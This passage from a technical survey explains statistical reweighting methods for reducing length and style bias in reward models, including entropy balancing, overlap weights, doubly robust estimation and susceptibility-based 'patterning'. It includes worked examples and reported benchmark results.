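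That theorem does not cover the scores of a neural network, but a simpler guarantee holds for reward models. If a Bradley-Terry model's score is a linear function of the balanced cues alone, fitting it to the weighted data gives each cue a coefficient of zero. When all coefficients are zero, the gradient of the weighted log loss is −½ Σ wᵢ dᵢ, which the balance constraint sets to zero. Because the loss is convex, this point is a minimum.

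In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, each pair has one longer response and one response with a list, not necessarily the same one. The longer response wins 625 times, and so does the response with the list.

| Chosen response | Pairs | Weight | Weighted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, with the list | 450 | 0.70 | 316 |
| Longer, without the list | 175 | 1.05 | 184 |
| Shorter, with the list | 175 | 1.05 | 184 |
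| Shorter, without the list | 200 | 1.58 | 316 |

If each cue difference is coded as +1 or −1, both cues have the same multiplier λ because they are equally imbalanced. The weights are proportional to e^(−2λ) in the top row, 1 in the middle rows and e^(2λ) in the bottom row. Balance requires 450 e^(−2λ) = 200 e^(2λ), so e^(2λ) = 1.5, and scaling the weights to average 1 gives the values in the table. Longer responses and responses with lists now each win 500 of the 1,000 weighted pairs. Inverse probability weights would be almost the same, at 0.72, 1, 1 and 1.63, and the effective sample size is about 900 either way.

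With a single yes-or-no cue, entropy balancing and inverse probability weighting give the same weights. If the longer response wins 600 of 1,000 pairs, balance requires those 600 to carry half the total weight and the other 400 to carry the rest. Entropy balancing keeps the weights as close to uniform as it can, so each of the 600 pairs gets 500/600 = 0.83 and each of the 400 gets 500/400 = 1.25. Inverse probability weighting gives the same values by dividing 0.5 by the probability of the label. Entropy balancing can improve on it only when there are several cues or when the cues take many values.

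### What balanced averages leave behind

Length can still strongly predict which response wins even when the average length difference between winners and losers is zero. Suppose 500 pairs differ by 100 words and the longer response wins 350 of them, while another 500 differ by 500 words and the longer response wins 300. Entropy balancing on the number of words brings the average difference to zero, but the longer response still wins 68% of the weighted pairs with the small gap and only 46% of those with the large gap. A neural network could learn to reward a little extra length and penalise a lot. Adding a second constraint, that the longer response must win half of the weighted pairs, would remove both imbalances.

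Real data have gaps of more than two sizes, so they may need more such constraints. To look for remaining curves, one can group responses by length and average the rewards in each group, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does when it compares trained reward models.

Length can also be balanced overall but imbalanced within each type of prompt. Suppose the longer response wins 70% of coding comparisons and 30% of an equal number of summaries, with similar length gaps in both. The average length difference between chosen and rejected responses is then zero, so entropy balancing on that average leaves the weights uniform, and a reward model can still learn to favour length in code and brevity in summaries. Preventing this takes a separate length constraint for each type of prompt. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that for yes-or-no covariates, balancing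 every interaction would remove all the bias due to those covariates, but the number of interactions grows exponentially with the number of covariates. Ten covariates produce 1,023 terms, including the covariates themselves.

Every added constraint also makes it more likely that no solution exists. Each pair can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its cue differences. A weighted average with positive weights always lies inside the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. If zero lies outside the hull, no weights can balance the cues. Positive weights also fail if zero lies on the hull's edge. For example, if the table's bottom row were empty, the remaining points would be (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which form a triangle with zero on one side. Balance would then require giving the 450 pairs in the top row no weight.

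Zhao and Percival show that, in Hainmueller's setting, entropy balancing requires a stronger condition than logistic regression to have a solution. For preference pairs, the two conditions are the same. Both methods fail when some weighted sum of the cues favours the chosen response in at least one pair and never favours the rejected response. This failure is easier to miss with logistic regression because software often penalises large coefficients, which still produces finite weights.

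Even when entropy balancing has a solution, it may give a few pairs very large weights. Hainmueller suggests trimming these and running the method again with the trimmed weights, instead of uniform ones, as the starting point. Unlike clipping, this keeps the balance exact. It cannot help with a single yes-or-no cue, because any method that balances the data must give the rarer outcome half the total weight.

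### Length as a continuous treatment

The constraints so far make cues independent of the label, at least on average. Entropy balancing can also treat length as the treatment and produce weights that balance content. Inverse probability weighting has to estimate densities for a continuous treatment like length.

Tübbicke (2020), in *Entropy Balancing for Continuous Treatments*, avoids that step. His method weights every unit so that the treatment has zero correlation with each covariate, while the averages of both stay as they were. In preference pairs, let T be the difference in length and X the difference in rated quality, both first response minus second. Swapping the responses reverses both signs but leaves the product T·X unchanged. If each pair enters in both orders, the averages of T and X are automatically zero, and the only constraint left is

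Σ wᵢ Tᵢ Xᵢ = 0, which gives weights proportional to e^(−γ Tᵢ Xᵢ)

When better responses tend to be longer, γ is positive, so a pair gets little weight if the better response is much longer and a lot of weight if it is much shorter. Suppose T and X only record which response is longer and which is better, and the better one is longer in 700 of 1,000 pairs. Each of those 700 pairs then gets a weight of 0.71, and each of the other 300 gets 1.67, the same as with inverse probability weighting.

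In Tübbicke's simulations, the method removed the correlations completely, even when selection was strong and the competing methods left some. Its effect estimates had similar or lower bias than theirs and always a lower root mean squared error. The weights can also reduce the effective sample size only slightly when the original correlations are mild, as in *Nonparametric Estimation of Population Average Dose-Response Curves using Entropy Balancing Weights* (2020), which matched three moments in a study where the treatment was a number of therapy sessions.

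Zero correlation rules out only a linear relationship, so nonlinear relationships can remain here too. Balancing length, bold text and lists together requires a constraint for every combination of cue and content measure. *Causal Effect Estimation for Multivariate Continuous Treatments* (2022) extends the method to several treatments and warns that the algorithm may find no solution when there are many treatments or covariates.

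Balancing content also requires representing it as numbers that capture meaningful similarities. Kallus illustrates this with images, where pixel-by-pixel matching is a poor measure of what two pictures have in common. His method trains one network to find remaining differences between the groups and another to choose weights that remove them. Applied to responses, the method would need to keep the first network from using length to tell the groups apart.

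### Balance from a propensity score

Imai and Ratkovic's covariate balancing propensity score chooses the coefficients of a logistic model so that the resulting inverse probability weights balance the covariates. For label balancing, the coefficients b must satisfy Σ dᵢ / σ(b·dᵢ) = 0. Analysts can also keep the usual conditions for fitting the labels, which gives more conditions than coefficients, and they can then use the size of the misfit to test the model. In one of Zhao and Percival's simulations, the method had lower variance than ordinary propensity weighting but some bias, while entropy balancing did well. The weights are still inverse probabilities, so they have no upper limit.

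Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, propose overlap weights, which weight each unit by the probability that it would have been in the other group. A treated unit with propensity score e gets 1 − e and an untreated one gets e, so no weight exceeds 1 before scaling. They prove that, if the outcomes are equally noisy everywhere, overlap weights give the lowest variance in large samples of any weights that balance the full covariate distributions.

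Their comparison of medical spending between White and Asian Americans, which treats group membership as the treatment, shows how much limiting the size of weights can matter. Inverse probability weighting gave one Asian woman with a very high body mass index 32.9% of the total weight of 1,446 Asian respondents, and it left several covariates further apart than no weighting did. Under overlap weights, the largest share was 0.09%, and the standard error of the estimated spending gap fell from $735 to $226.

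The estimate itself fell from $2,253 to $1,274, partly because the two estimates cover different populations. The inverse probability estimate covers everyone in the sample, while the overlap estimate covers people whose characteristics could plausibly have put them in either group. *Causal inference in absence of positivity* (Matsouaka and Zhou, 2020) defends overlap weights in medicine, where they focus the estimate on patients for whom doctors could reasonably choose either treatment. It argues that balance constraints alone cannot fix data in which some patients would never receive one of the treatments.

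For preference pairs, the overlap weight is one minus the probability that the cue model gave to the observed label, or 1 − σ(b·dᵢ). Li and colleagues prove that overlap weights from an ordinary logistic regression exactly balance the average of every covariate in the regression. For pairs, this follows because fitting the cue model sets the slope of its log loss, −Σ (1 − σ(b·dᵢ)) dᵢ, to zero, so the weighted cue differences sum to zero. The logistic regression used for inverse probability weights can therefore supply exactly balanced weights if we subtract its probabilities from 1 instead of dividing by them. Khan, Schaffernicht and Stork (2025), in *DFW*, present the same formula as a new method and report that it outperforms overlap weights. For two treatments the weights are identical, so any difference must come from how they estimated the probabilities or ran the comparison.

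If the cue model is accurate and assigns probability p to the observed label, inverse probability weights are proportional to 1/p, entropy balancing weights to √((1 − p)/p), and overlap weights to 1 − p. All three balance the cues, but they give different weight to pairs where the cues strongly predict the winner. In the earlier example dataset, the cues predict the winner with 60% probability in 900 pairs and with 95% probability in the other 100, which contain five upsets.

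| Weights | Largest weight | Share of total weight on the 100 lopsided pairs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability | 10.0 | 10% | 683 |
| Entropy balancing | 4.7 | 4.7% | 856 |
| Overlap | 2.2 | 2.2% | 883 |

The gain in effective sample size comes from giving the lopsided pairs less weight. Ben-Michael and colleagues explain that inverse probability weights are the only ones that balance every function of the covariates and still represent the whole population. With one more constraint, entropy balancing could keep the lopsided pairs at 10%, but the weights on the five upsets would then return to 10.

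Overlap weights give the five pairs in which a short, plain response beat a long, formatted and agreeable one about 1% of the total weight, compared with 5% under inverse probability weighting. Whether to accept this smaller share depends on what the reward model will have to score. These pairs are the most similar in the data to the Hard pairs of RM-Bench. A language model trained to maximise reward may well produce long, formatted responses, so the reward model will need to judge such contrasts correctly.

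## Propensity scores for selective feedback and for how responses were sampled

Few published papers use propensity scores to balance length or formatting. Most preference-learning papers that use them correct for which responses users give feedback on, or for which responses a language model happened to produce. Both corrections can make a reward model more accurate and remove some length bias, but neither changes the labellers' own preferences.

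### Which responses get feedback

In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) train reward models on chatbot users' clicks, copies and upvotes. Users mostly give feedback on answers they feel strongly about, so the answers with feedback are an unrepresentative sample of those the reward model will have to score. (*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* uses the name CausalRM for a different method, which does target length and sycophancy.)

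Wang and colleagues weight each response by its propensity, here the probability that a user gives feedback on it. The standard loss of this kind is

(1/N) Σ oᵢ ℓᵢ / eᵢ

where N counts all responses, with or without feedback, oᵢ is 1 if the user gave feedback and 0 otherwise, eᵢ is the propensity, and ℓᵢ is the loss on the label. This is Horvitz and Thompson's survey weighting with feedback in place of selection, so on average the loss is what it would be if users had rated everything. Positivity matters here too, since no weight can make up for a kind of response that never gets feedback.

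Language models trained with the resulting rewards improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two tests of how safely a model handles harmful requests. Wang and colleagues report that the reward model's mean absolute error was 0.27 on HelpSteer, 0.225 on UltraFeedback and 0.119 on PKU-SafeRLHF, three public datasets of rated responses. None of these figures measures how much the reward model's score rises when a response gets longer.

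Some kinds of feedback can only be positive. A user who copies a response probably liked it, but one who doesn't may have liked it too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, treat copying as dependent on both whether the user likes the response and whether they are inclined to act. For example, users often copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation.

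ImplicitRM trains one network to predict liking and another to predict acting. Suppose the predicted chance that a user likes a response is 60% and the predicted chance that the user acts is 50%. The chance that the user copies the response is then 30%. If the user doesn't copy it, the chance that they liked it is 0.3/0.7 = 43%, so ImplicitRM counts the response as 43% liked and 57% disliked.

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM by hiding some of the ratings in the same three datasets. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain. The doubly robust method combines propensity weights with predictions of the missing labels.

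| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weights | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

On HelpSteer, plain propensity weights did worse than no correction. ImplicitRM attributes this to the weighted methods still counting a response as disliked whenever it wasn't copied.

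In this simulation, the chance that a user acts depended only on whether the response was good, so it did not test selection by length or format. Such selection would be hard to correct from copying data alone, because the copy rate is the product of how often users like a response and how often they copy the ones they like. If users copy 30% of long answers and 15% of short ones, they may like long answers twice as often, or they may be twice as likely to copy the long answers they like. ImplicitRM's loss is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the estimated probabilities are correct.

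### When the feedback is wrong

CausalRM also deals with mistaken feedback. It replaces the ordinary loss with one that models how the errors arise, so that the errors cancel on average. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, derive a loss of this kind for a method that uses no propensity scores. Let μ be the probability that a good response receives a bad label, and ν the probability that a bad response receives a good one. If ℓ₁ is the loss for a good label and ℓ₀ the loss for a bad one, the corrected losses are

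good label: [(1 − ν) ℓ₁ − μ ℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

bad label: [(1 − μ) ℓ₀ − ν ℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

For a bad, long-winded response with μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a good label contributes 1.17ℓ₁ − 0.17ℓ₀ and a bad label contributes 1.5ℓ₀ − 0.5ℓ₁. The good label occurs 30% of the time and the bad one 70%, so the ℓ₁ terms cancel and the average is ℓ₀, the loss for the correct label.

The error rates vary from response to response and usually cannot be identified from noisy labels alone. Pan and colleagues therefore set aside 5% of the training data with clean labels. They train a network to predict μ and ν for each response and use its predictions to estimate the true labels. They then adjust the network until the responses and estimated labels together resemble the clean set. They measure resemblance with optimal transport, the least total movement of probability mass needed to turn one distribution into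 the other.

With some of the other labels deliberately flipped, CleanRM raised R² from −0.19 to 0.34 on HelpSteer, from 0.38 to 0.48 on UltraFeedback and from 0.65 to 0.80 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of 20 competing methods reached 0.29, 0.47 and 0.77. A version of CleanRM with one error rate for all responses reached 0.10 on HelpSteer, so letting the rate vary between responses accounted for a little under half of the gain on that dataset.

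The clean labels in these experiments are the datasets' own ratings. If the raters favoured long responses, CleanRM learns to favour them too. A developer could instead collect clean labels from experts who check the content and disregard length. Ordinary labels that reward padding would then count as errors, and ν would be higher for padded responses. The clean set would need to include enough padded responses, and the method would have to be extended to preference pairs, because CleanRM currently handles only ratings of single responses.

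### Which texts the language model produced

The texts that people have rated also differ from the texts that a language model will write after training. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) addresses this problem for data in which each text has a single numerical rating, such as its number of upvotes on Reddit. The paper aims to estimate how highly readers in general would rate a language model's output.

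One obstacle is that readers choose what to read. People who use hate speech are more likely both to read hateful posts and to rate them highly. Similarly, in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, experts' interests shape both the prompts and the labels. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by using experiments that randomly assign texts to readers.

Random assignment doesn't make the texts representative of what the language model writes. Causal preference optimisation (CPO) corrects for that with importance weights, which are ratios of two probabilities. It trains the language model f to maximise

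V = average of [P_f(x) / P_R(x)] · y

where y is a reader's rating of text x, P_f(x) is the probability that the language model writes x, and P_R(x) is the probability of x in the experiment. Suppose 20% of the texts in the experiment are vivid and the rest plain, while the language model writes vivid texts half the time. Vivid texts get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and plain ones 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If readers give vivid texts 60 points on average and plain ones 40, the weighted average is 50, compared with 44 in the raw data.

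Real weights of this kind vary far more, because they are calculated over whole texts and small differences multiply. If the language model gives every word a probability 5% higher than the experiment's distribution does, a 200-word text gets a weight of about 17,000. Longer texts can therefore get more extreme weights, very large or very small, regardless of how readers react to length.

The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds an outcome model ĝ that predicts the rating of any text:

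V = average over rated texts of [P_f(x) / P_R(x)] · (y − ĝ(x)) + average of ĝ(x) over texts from f

The second term is the predicted rating of the language model's own texts, and the first uses the prediction errors on rated texts to correct it. The estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the outcome model is right. If the weights are right, the first term equals the average prediction error over the language model's texts, so adding it removes the error. If the outcome model is right, the errors average to zero for every text, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

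In the example, suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts 45 for every text, so the second term is 45. Plain texts are 5 points below the prediction and vivid ones are 15 above it, so the first term is 0.8 × 0.625 × (−5) + 0.2 × 2.5 × 15 = 5, and the total is 50, the correct value. If the outcome model is correct but every weight is wrongly set to 1, the first term is 0 and the second is 50, so the total is still correct. If both are wrong in these ways, the estimate is 44.

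Lin and colleagues tried both versions on Llama 2 7B with two datasets. In one, annotators marked social media comments as hateful or not. In the other, people read short texts about the Hong Kong protests and rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong. GPT-4 compared the trained models' outputs on 2,000 prompts per dataset. DR-CPO did best on hate speech, and plain CPO did best on the Hong Kong texts, where ratings were hard to predict and the outcome model may have added noise. GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with each other, but that agreement was weak (a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

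In their test of confounding, Lin and colleagues reversed the sign of every Hong Kong rating used to train the outcome model, so that it predicted low ratings for texts that readers had found persuasive. A language model trained with this outcome model alone got significantly worse. DR-CPO, which still had the original ratings in its weighted term, improved, but they do not explain why.

This is a severe test of a bad outcome model, but it differs from style bias because the ratings that let DR-CPO succeed despite that model came from randomly assigned readers. Random assignment does not change what readers like, so if they had liked longer texts, both versions would have trained the language model to write longer ones.

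### Doubly robust estimates from preference pairs

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to preference pairs. The method estimates how often labellers would prefer a response from the language model in training to one from the reference policy, the model that wrote the responses in the data. A preference model, such as a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, replaces the outcome model. The weight of a response is its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference policy. Developers may have to estimate the reference policy, since the responses can come from an unknown model or a mixture of several.

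Xu and colleagues derive bounds on how far the trained model falls short of the best one. In the bound for their method, the errors in the reference policy and the preference model appear only as a product, so a small error in either keeps the term small. The bounds for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, and DPO contain in full the errors of the reward model and the reference policy, respectively.

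One experiment tested double robustness with a language model that wrote film reviews and a sentiment classifier that supplied the labels, so the true preference rate could be computed (0.681). The wrong reference policy was the language model before fine-tuning, and the wrong preference model gave random numbers between 0 and 1. Over 500 simulations, the error became much smaller as the data grew when either the reference policy or the preference model was correct. When both were wrong, the error stayed large and hardly improved beyond 800 pairs.

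Xu and colleagues also trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reference policy trained on only a filtered part of the data. With GPT-4o as the judge, their summaries won 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons against those from seven variants of DPO. On a dialogue dataset whose labels probably fit the Bradley-Terry model poorly, the version of their method with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat PPO in 57% of comparisons and roughly matched DPO. Win rates like these can partly reflect the judge's bias toward length. On a separate benchmark with a GPT-4 judge, adjusting for length raised one method's win rate from 54% to 76%.

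The doubly robust estimate can help when a reward model exaggerates the labellers' preference for length. Suppose long and short responses are equally good, but labellers choose the long one in 60% of mixed pairs (one long, one short), and the reward model predicts 80%. The reference policy writes long responses half the time, and the new model always does. Under the labellers' preferences, the new model should win 55% of comparisons, because it wins 60% against short responses and 50% against long ones. Using the reward model alone would give 65%. The doubly robust estimate gives long responses a weight of 2 and short ones a weight of 0. Mixed pairs are half of the data, so the reward model's 20-point error in them produces a correction of −10 points, which brings the estimate back to 55%. That is still 5 points above an even split because labellers prefer length, and training still rewards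 the new model for those points.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies a related correction to the training of the reward model itself. The method first trains a more flexible preference model. It then takes the ordinary loss on the labelled pairs, subtracts the loss that the preference model predicts for those pairs, and adds the loss it predicts for fresh pairs from the reference policy. If the reference policy is right, the two extra terms cancel on average, and the reward model depends less on which pairs happened to be in the data. But the average loss is then unchanged, so with enough data the method produces the same reward model as ordinary training, including any length bonus.

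### Why a taste for length survives

Correcting for who gives feedback has the same limit. Suppose long and short responses are equally good, but users like the long ones more often and are also more likely to copy a response they like if it is long.

| | Long responses | Short responses |
|---|---|---|
| Users like the response | 70% | 50% |
| Users copy a response they like | 60% | 20% |
| Users copy the response | 42% | 10% |
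| Estimated liking after weighting | 70% | 50% |

Dividing the overall copy rates by the propensities gives the exact shares of responses that users like, 0.42/0.6 = 0.7 and 0.10/0.2 = 0.5. The length bonus of a reward model that predicts these rates from length alone falls from 1.87 points to 0.85. Weighting removes the part of the bonus that came from copying habits. The remaining 0.85 points come from users' taste for length, even though the long responses are no better.

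Sometimes the weights don't reduce the length bonus at all. Suppose users have the same tastes but give a thumbs up to 60% of the responses they like and a thumbs down to 20% of those they dislike, whatever the length. Then 1,000 long responses get 420 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down, or 7 to 1, and 1,000 short ones get 300 and 100, or 3 to 1. Weighting restores the true counts, which are 700 liked and 300 disliked for long responses and 500 of each for short ones. The odds for long responses are 2.33 times the odds for short ones both before and after weighting, so the bonus stays at 0.85 points.

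Weighting can shift the length bonus if people who give feedback have different tastes from those who don't. Tastes did vary in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which detected praise of detail from 32% of participants and praise of brevity from 12%. Participants who asked more often for shorter responses gave length less weight in their judgements. Feedback weighted to represent all users would therefore reflect their average taste for length, which may not be zero.

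Removing that taste requires a method that targets length itself. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* proposes DeconfoundLM, which removes the effect of known confounders from the reward signal. In simulations, it scored over 16% higher than the baselines, which included ODIN, an earlier method for debiasing rewards. Another option is doubly robust estimation with length as the treatment. Content-balancing weights would replace the importance weights, and the outcome model would predict the labeller's choice from length and content. If all the relevant content were measured, this would estimate how strongly labellers respond to length, even if one of the two models were wrong. A developer could then subtract that effect from the reward.

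## The case for weighting pairs by their measured effect on the model

Label-balancing and content-balancing weights both require someone to name and measure a cue first. Two pairs with the same cue differences and the same label get the same label-balancing weight, even if training on one makes the reward model favour length and training on the other makes it better at spotting errors. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues instead weight each pair by its estimated effect on the trained model. They see the bias as a joint product of the data and the learning process, so a pair's weight cannot be determined from statistics of the data alone. The developer specifies a change in benchmark losses rather than a list of cues. In principle, this also works for biases that a script cannot count, as long as a benchmark exposes them.

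### From benchmark losses to weights

Wang and Murfet (2026) introduced the method on small models in *Patterning*. Patterning works backwards from a desired result to the training data that would produce it, whereas interpretability research studies a trained network to find out what it has learned. In one experiment, small networks classifying bracket sequences could reach perfect accuracy on the training data either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Reweighting that data changed how many networks used each strategy. Similarly, a reward model can fit many preference pairs either by judging content or by relying on style.

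Patterning a reward model starts with a training run on unweighted data. The developer then picks *observables*, the quantities to change. Wang and colleagues use the model's average log loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard splits of RM-Bench. A model that relies on style has a low loss on Easy pairs, where style favours the correct response, and a high loss on Hard pairs, where style favours the wrong one.

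Retraining the model once for every pair would show directly how each pair affects these losses, but nobody can afford 74,508 retrainings. Patterning estimates the effects from random variation around the trained model. A sampler takes gradient steps with added noise and so collects slightly different versions of the network, drawn roughly from the distribution

p(θ) ∝ exp(−nβ L(θ) − (γ/2) ‖θ − θ*‖²)

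where θ stands for the network's parameters, θ* for their values after training, n for the number of pairs and L for the average training loss. A larger β favours versions that fit the training data well, and a larger γ keeps them close to the trained model. Bayesian statisticians call such a distribution a posterior.

Now move a small share h of the total weight onto one pair with loss ℓ. The training loss changes by h(ℓ − L), which multiplies the probability of each version by exp(−nβh(ℓ − L)), or about 1 − nβh(ℓ − L). Versions that handle the pair well become more probable. After rescaling, the expected value of an observable φ changes by −nβh times its covariance with ℓ − L. Dropping the constants leaves the pair's *susceptibility*:

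χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Suppose the sampler finds two equally probable versions of the model, A and B, with the same average training loss. On a pair in which the longer response won, A has a loss of 0.4 and B a loss of 0.6. A relies more on length, so its loss is 0.2 on Easy and 0.9 on Hard, compared with 0.4 and 0.7 for B. The pair's loss therefore has a covariance of 0.01 with the Easy loss and −0.01 with the Hard loss. The susceptibilities have the opposite signs, −0.01 for Easy and +0.01 for Hard, so giving this pair more weight should lower the Easy loss and raise the Hard loss.

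The term "susceptibility" comes from physics, where it describes how a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) simulate a magnet divided into halves by a wall with one small gap. At some moderate temperatures, the random fluctuations of a single spin covaried more than 25 times as strongly with its own half as with the other. Those covariances predict, without anyone applying a field, how each half would respond to a field at that spin.

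With three observables and 74,508 pairs, the susceptibilities form a matrix X with three rows. The developer sets a target dμ for the change in the three losses and looks for changes s to the weights that satisfy X s = dμ. Many do, and patterning takes the one with the smallest sum of squares, which the pseudo-inverse of X supplies:

s = Xᵀ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹ dμ, and the weight of pair j is 1 + α sⱼ

where α sets the strength. With a single observable, this formula changes each weight in proportion to the pair's own susceptibility. Take four pairs whose susceptibilities for the Hard loss are +2, +1, −1 and −2 in some small unit. Their squares sum to 10, so lowering the Hard loss by 5 units at α = 1 takes changes of −1, −0.5, +0.5 and +1. The weights become 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. With several observables, the middle term corrects for pairs that affect more than one of them.

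The problem resembles entropy balancing, which also finds nearly uniform weights that satisfy a few constraints. But patterning constrains the model's predicted losses instead of the average cue differences, and minimising squared changes allows negative weights. In the example, a target of −6 units would give the first pair a weight of −0.2.

Training with a negative weight on a pair's log loss would be unstable, because the model could lower the total loss without limit by getting that pair more and more wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore swap the chosen and rejected responses and use the absolute value of the weight. Propensity weights and entropy-balancing weights never reverse a label in this way. The swap is a heuristic. If the model scores the originally chosen response f points higher, the swapped pair's gradient is e^f times as large as the one the negative weight would have produced.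 The two gradients are the same when the scores are equal, but at a lead of three points the swapped pair's is about 20 times as large.

Wang and Murfet show that reweighting cannot move the observables in a given direction if no combination of pairs does. If the available pairs have only a weak effect in that direction, the pseudo-inverse produces large changes to the weights to make up for it.

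### Results for a 9-billion-parameter reward model

Wang and colleagues applied the method to Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Skywork preference collection. They removed 2,504 pairs in which truncation had made the two responses identical, which left 74,508. After trying several targets, they chose (2, −1, −2) for the Easy, Normal and Hard losses, with α = 250. They chose to raise the Easy loss because part of the model's success on Easy pairs comes from style. They then retrained the reward model from the same starting point, once with each of five random seeds.

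The table gives average accuracy in per cent. RewardBench 2 is a broader benchmark whose prompts and responses are independent of both the training data and RM-Bench. The last row is for a finer target with fifteen observables.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Patterning, three losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
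| Patterning, fifteen losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three losses, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard pairs (standard error 1.2) and fell by 14.0 on Easy pairs, shrinking the gap between them from 45 points to 17. Accuracy also fell by 1.5 points on Normal pairs, where style cannot help, by 0.4 points overall, and by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2. These results suggest that the reward model became less reliant on style but no better at judging content.

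A milder setting, (4, −1, −2) with α = 100, raised Hard by 9.2 points and changed RewardBench 2 by −0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.6. Developers can therefore get most of the gain on Hard while losing little on RewardBench 2.

The changes differed greatly between subjects. On chat prompts, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% and Easy accuracy fell from 90.5% to 65.5%. The two are now nearly equal, but both are below the 74.3% on Normal pairs, so differences in style apparently still affect the scores, though no longer in a consistent direction. On code, Hard accuracy barely changed, from 29.1% to 29.4%, and the bias remained. This may be because the Skywork data contains too few pairs that move the Easy and Hard losses on code in opposite directions.

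The patterning weights averaged 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.56, and 5.3% were negative, so about 3,900 pairs had their labels swapped. The effective sample size was at least 75% of the data, compared with 93–99% in open datasets weighted to balance labels by length. The patterning weights fell as the chosen response got longer relative to the rejected one, but their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23. Correlations with lists and headers were weaker and nearly vanished among pairs of similar length.

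The theory covers only very small changes to the weights, and the changes used here are larger. Taken literally, the first-order formula predicts that the three-loss target would raise the Easy loss by about 2, although a model that scores every response equally has a loss of only 0.69. Wang and colleagues therefore use the theory only to choose the direction of the change and set its size by experiment. They also note that the sampler's bias is hard to bound. Elliott and Murfet add that a good estimate of the susceptibilities may not give a good estimate of their pseudo-inverse, but that adding a small constant to the diagonal of X Xᵀ before inverting it would fix this. Wang and colleagues did not test that correction.

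### The failure on safety prompts

The worst side effect was on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. In these pairs, the correct response answers the question and the wrong one refuses. Accuracy on the Easy pairs of this kind fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.

Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the training data. They searched for pairs in which only the rejected response was a refusal, and found 3,466 with an average weight of 0.51. Weights were lowest in the 2,112 pairs whose chosen response was more than twice as long as the refusal, averaging 0.27. Of these pairs, 27% had negative weights, so retraining rewarded the refusal over the answer in more than 500 cases. Nearly all of the 2,112 came from WildGuard, a safety dataset in which full answers to innocent questions are preferred to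 short refusals.

Length accounts for about 60% of the reduction. Pairs with a similar length ratio but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56, so the refusals must explain the rest. The Easy split of RM-Bench contains the same contrast between a long answer and a short refusal. Raising the loss on all Easy pairs therefore treated a correct preference for answering as a preference for length.

To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues set the 2,112 weights back to 1 and trained again. The drop in Easy accuracy on these prompts shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, while the overall gain on Hard rose slightly, from 14.2 to 14.6 points, and the drop on RewardBench 2 stayed at 1.4. So the weights on these pairs, which make up under 3% of the data, caused about two-thirds of the drop in Easy accuracy and contributed nothing to the debiasing.

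The fifteen-observable target was meant to avoid such damage. It splits the Easy, Normal and Hard losses by subject (chat, code, mathematics, prompts the model should refuse and prompts it should answer) and sets a separate target change for each of the fifteen. Easy accuracy on the prompts it should answer fell by only 1.7 points. Overall accuracy on Hard rose by 10.2 points, a smaller gain than before, but Easy accuracy fell by only 5.6 points and the overall RM-Bench score rose by 1.7.

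These weights are almost uncorrelated with length, which suggests that they do something other than penalise long responses. They also change the data more, reversing the labels of 18.1% of the pairs (about 13,500). The finer target improved the score on the benchmark that defined it, but the score on RewardBench 2, which is independent of the target, fell by 4.3 points, three times as much as before.

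Two sources in the data show how the weights differ from a measure of quality. Magpie Ultra's 22,624 pairs set responses from an instruction-tuned model against often garbled text from a base model. Giving these pairs more weight would lower most of the fifteen losses, but Patterning gives them less because they help most on Easy pairs. It gives more weight to OffsetBias, a collection built to counter style bias. One OffsetBias prompt asks for a way to reduce water pollution, and the preferred response is a one-sentence answer rather than a long, formatted response about air pollution.

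### Reusing the weights on other models

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, and every new target needs a full retraining. Label-balancing weights need only a logistic regression on a few cue differences. Part of the case for patterning therefore depends on whether developers can reuse the weights. Wang and colleagues trained three other models with the weights computed on Gemma 2 9B.

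| Model, three-loss weights | Easy | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 |
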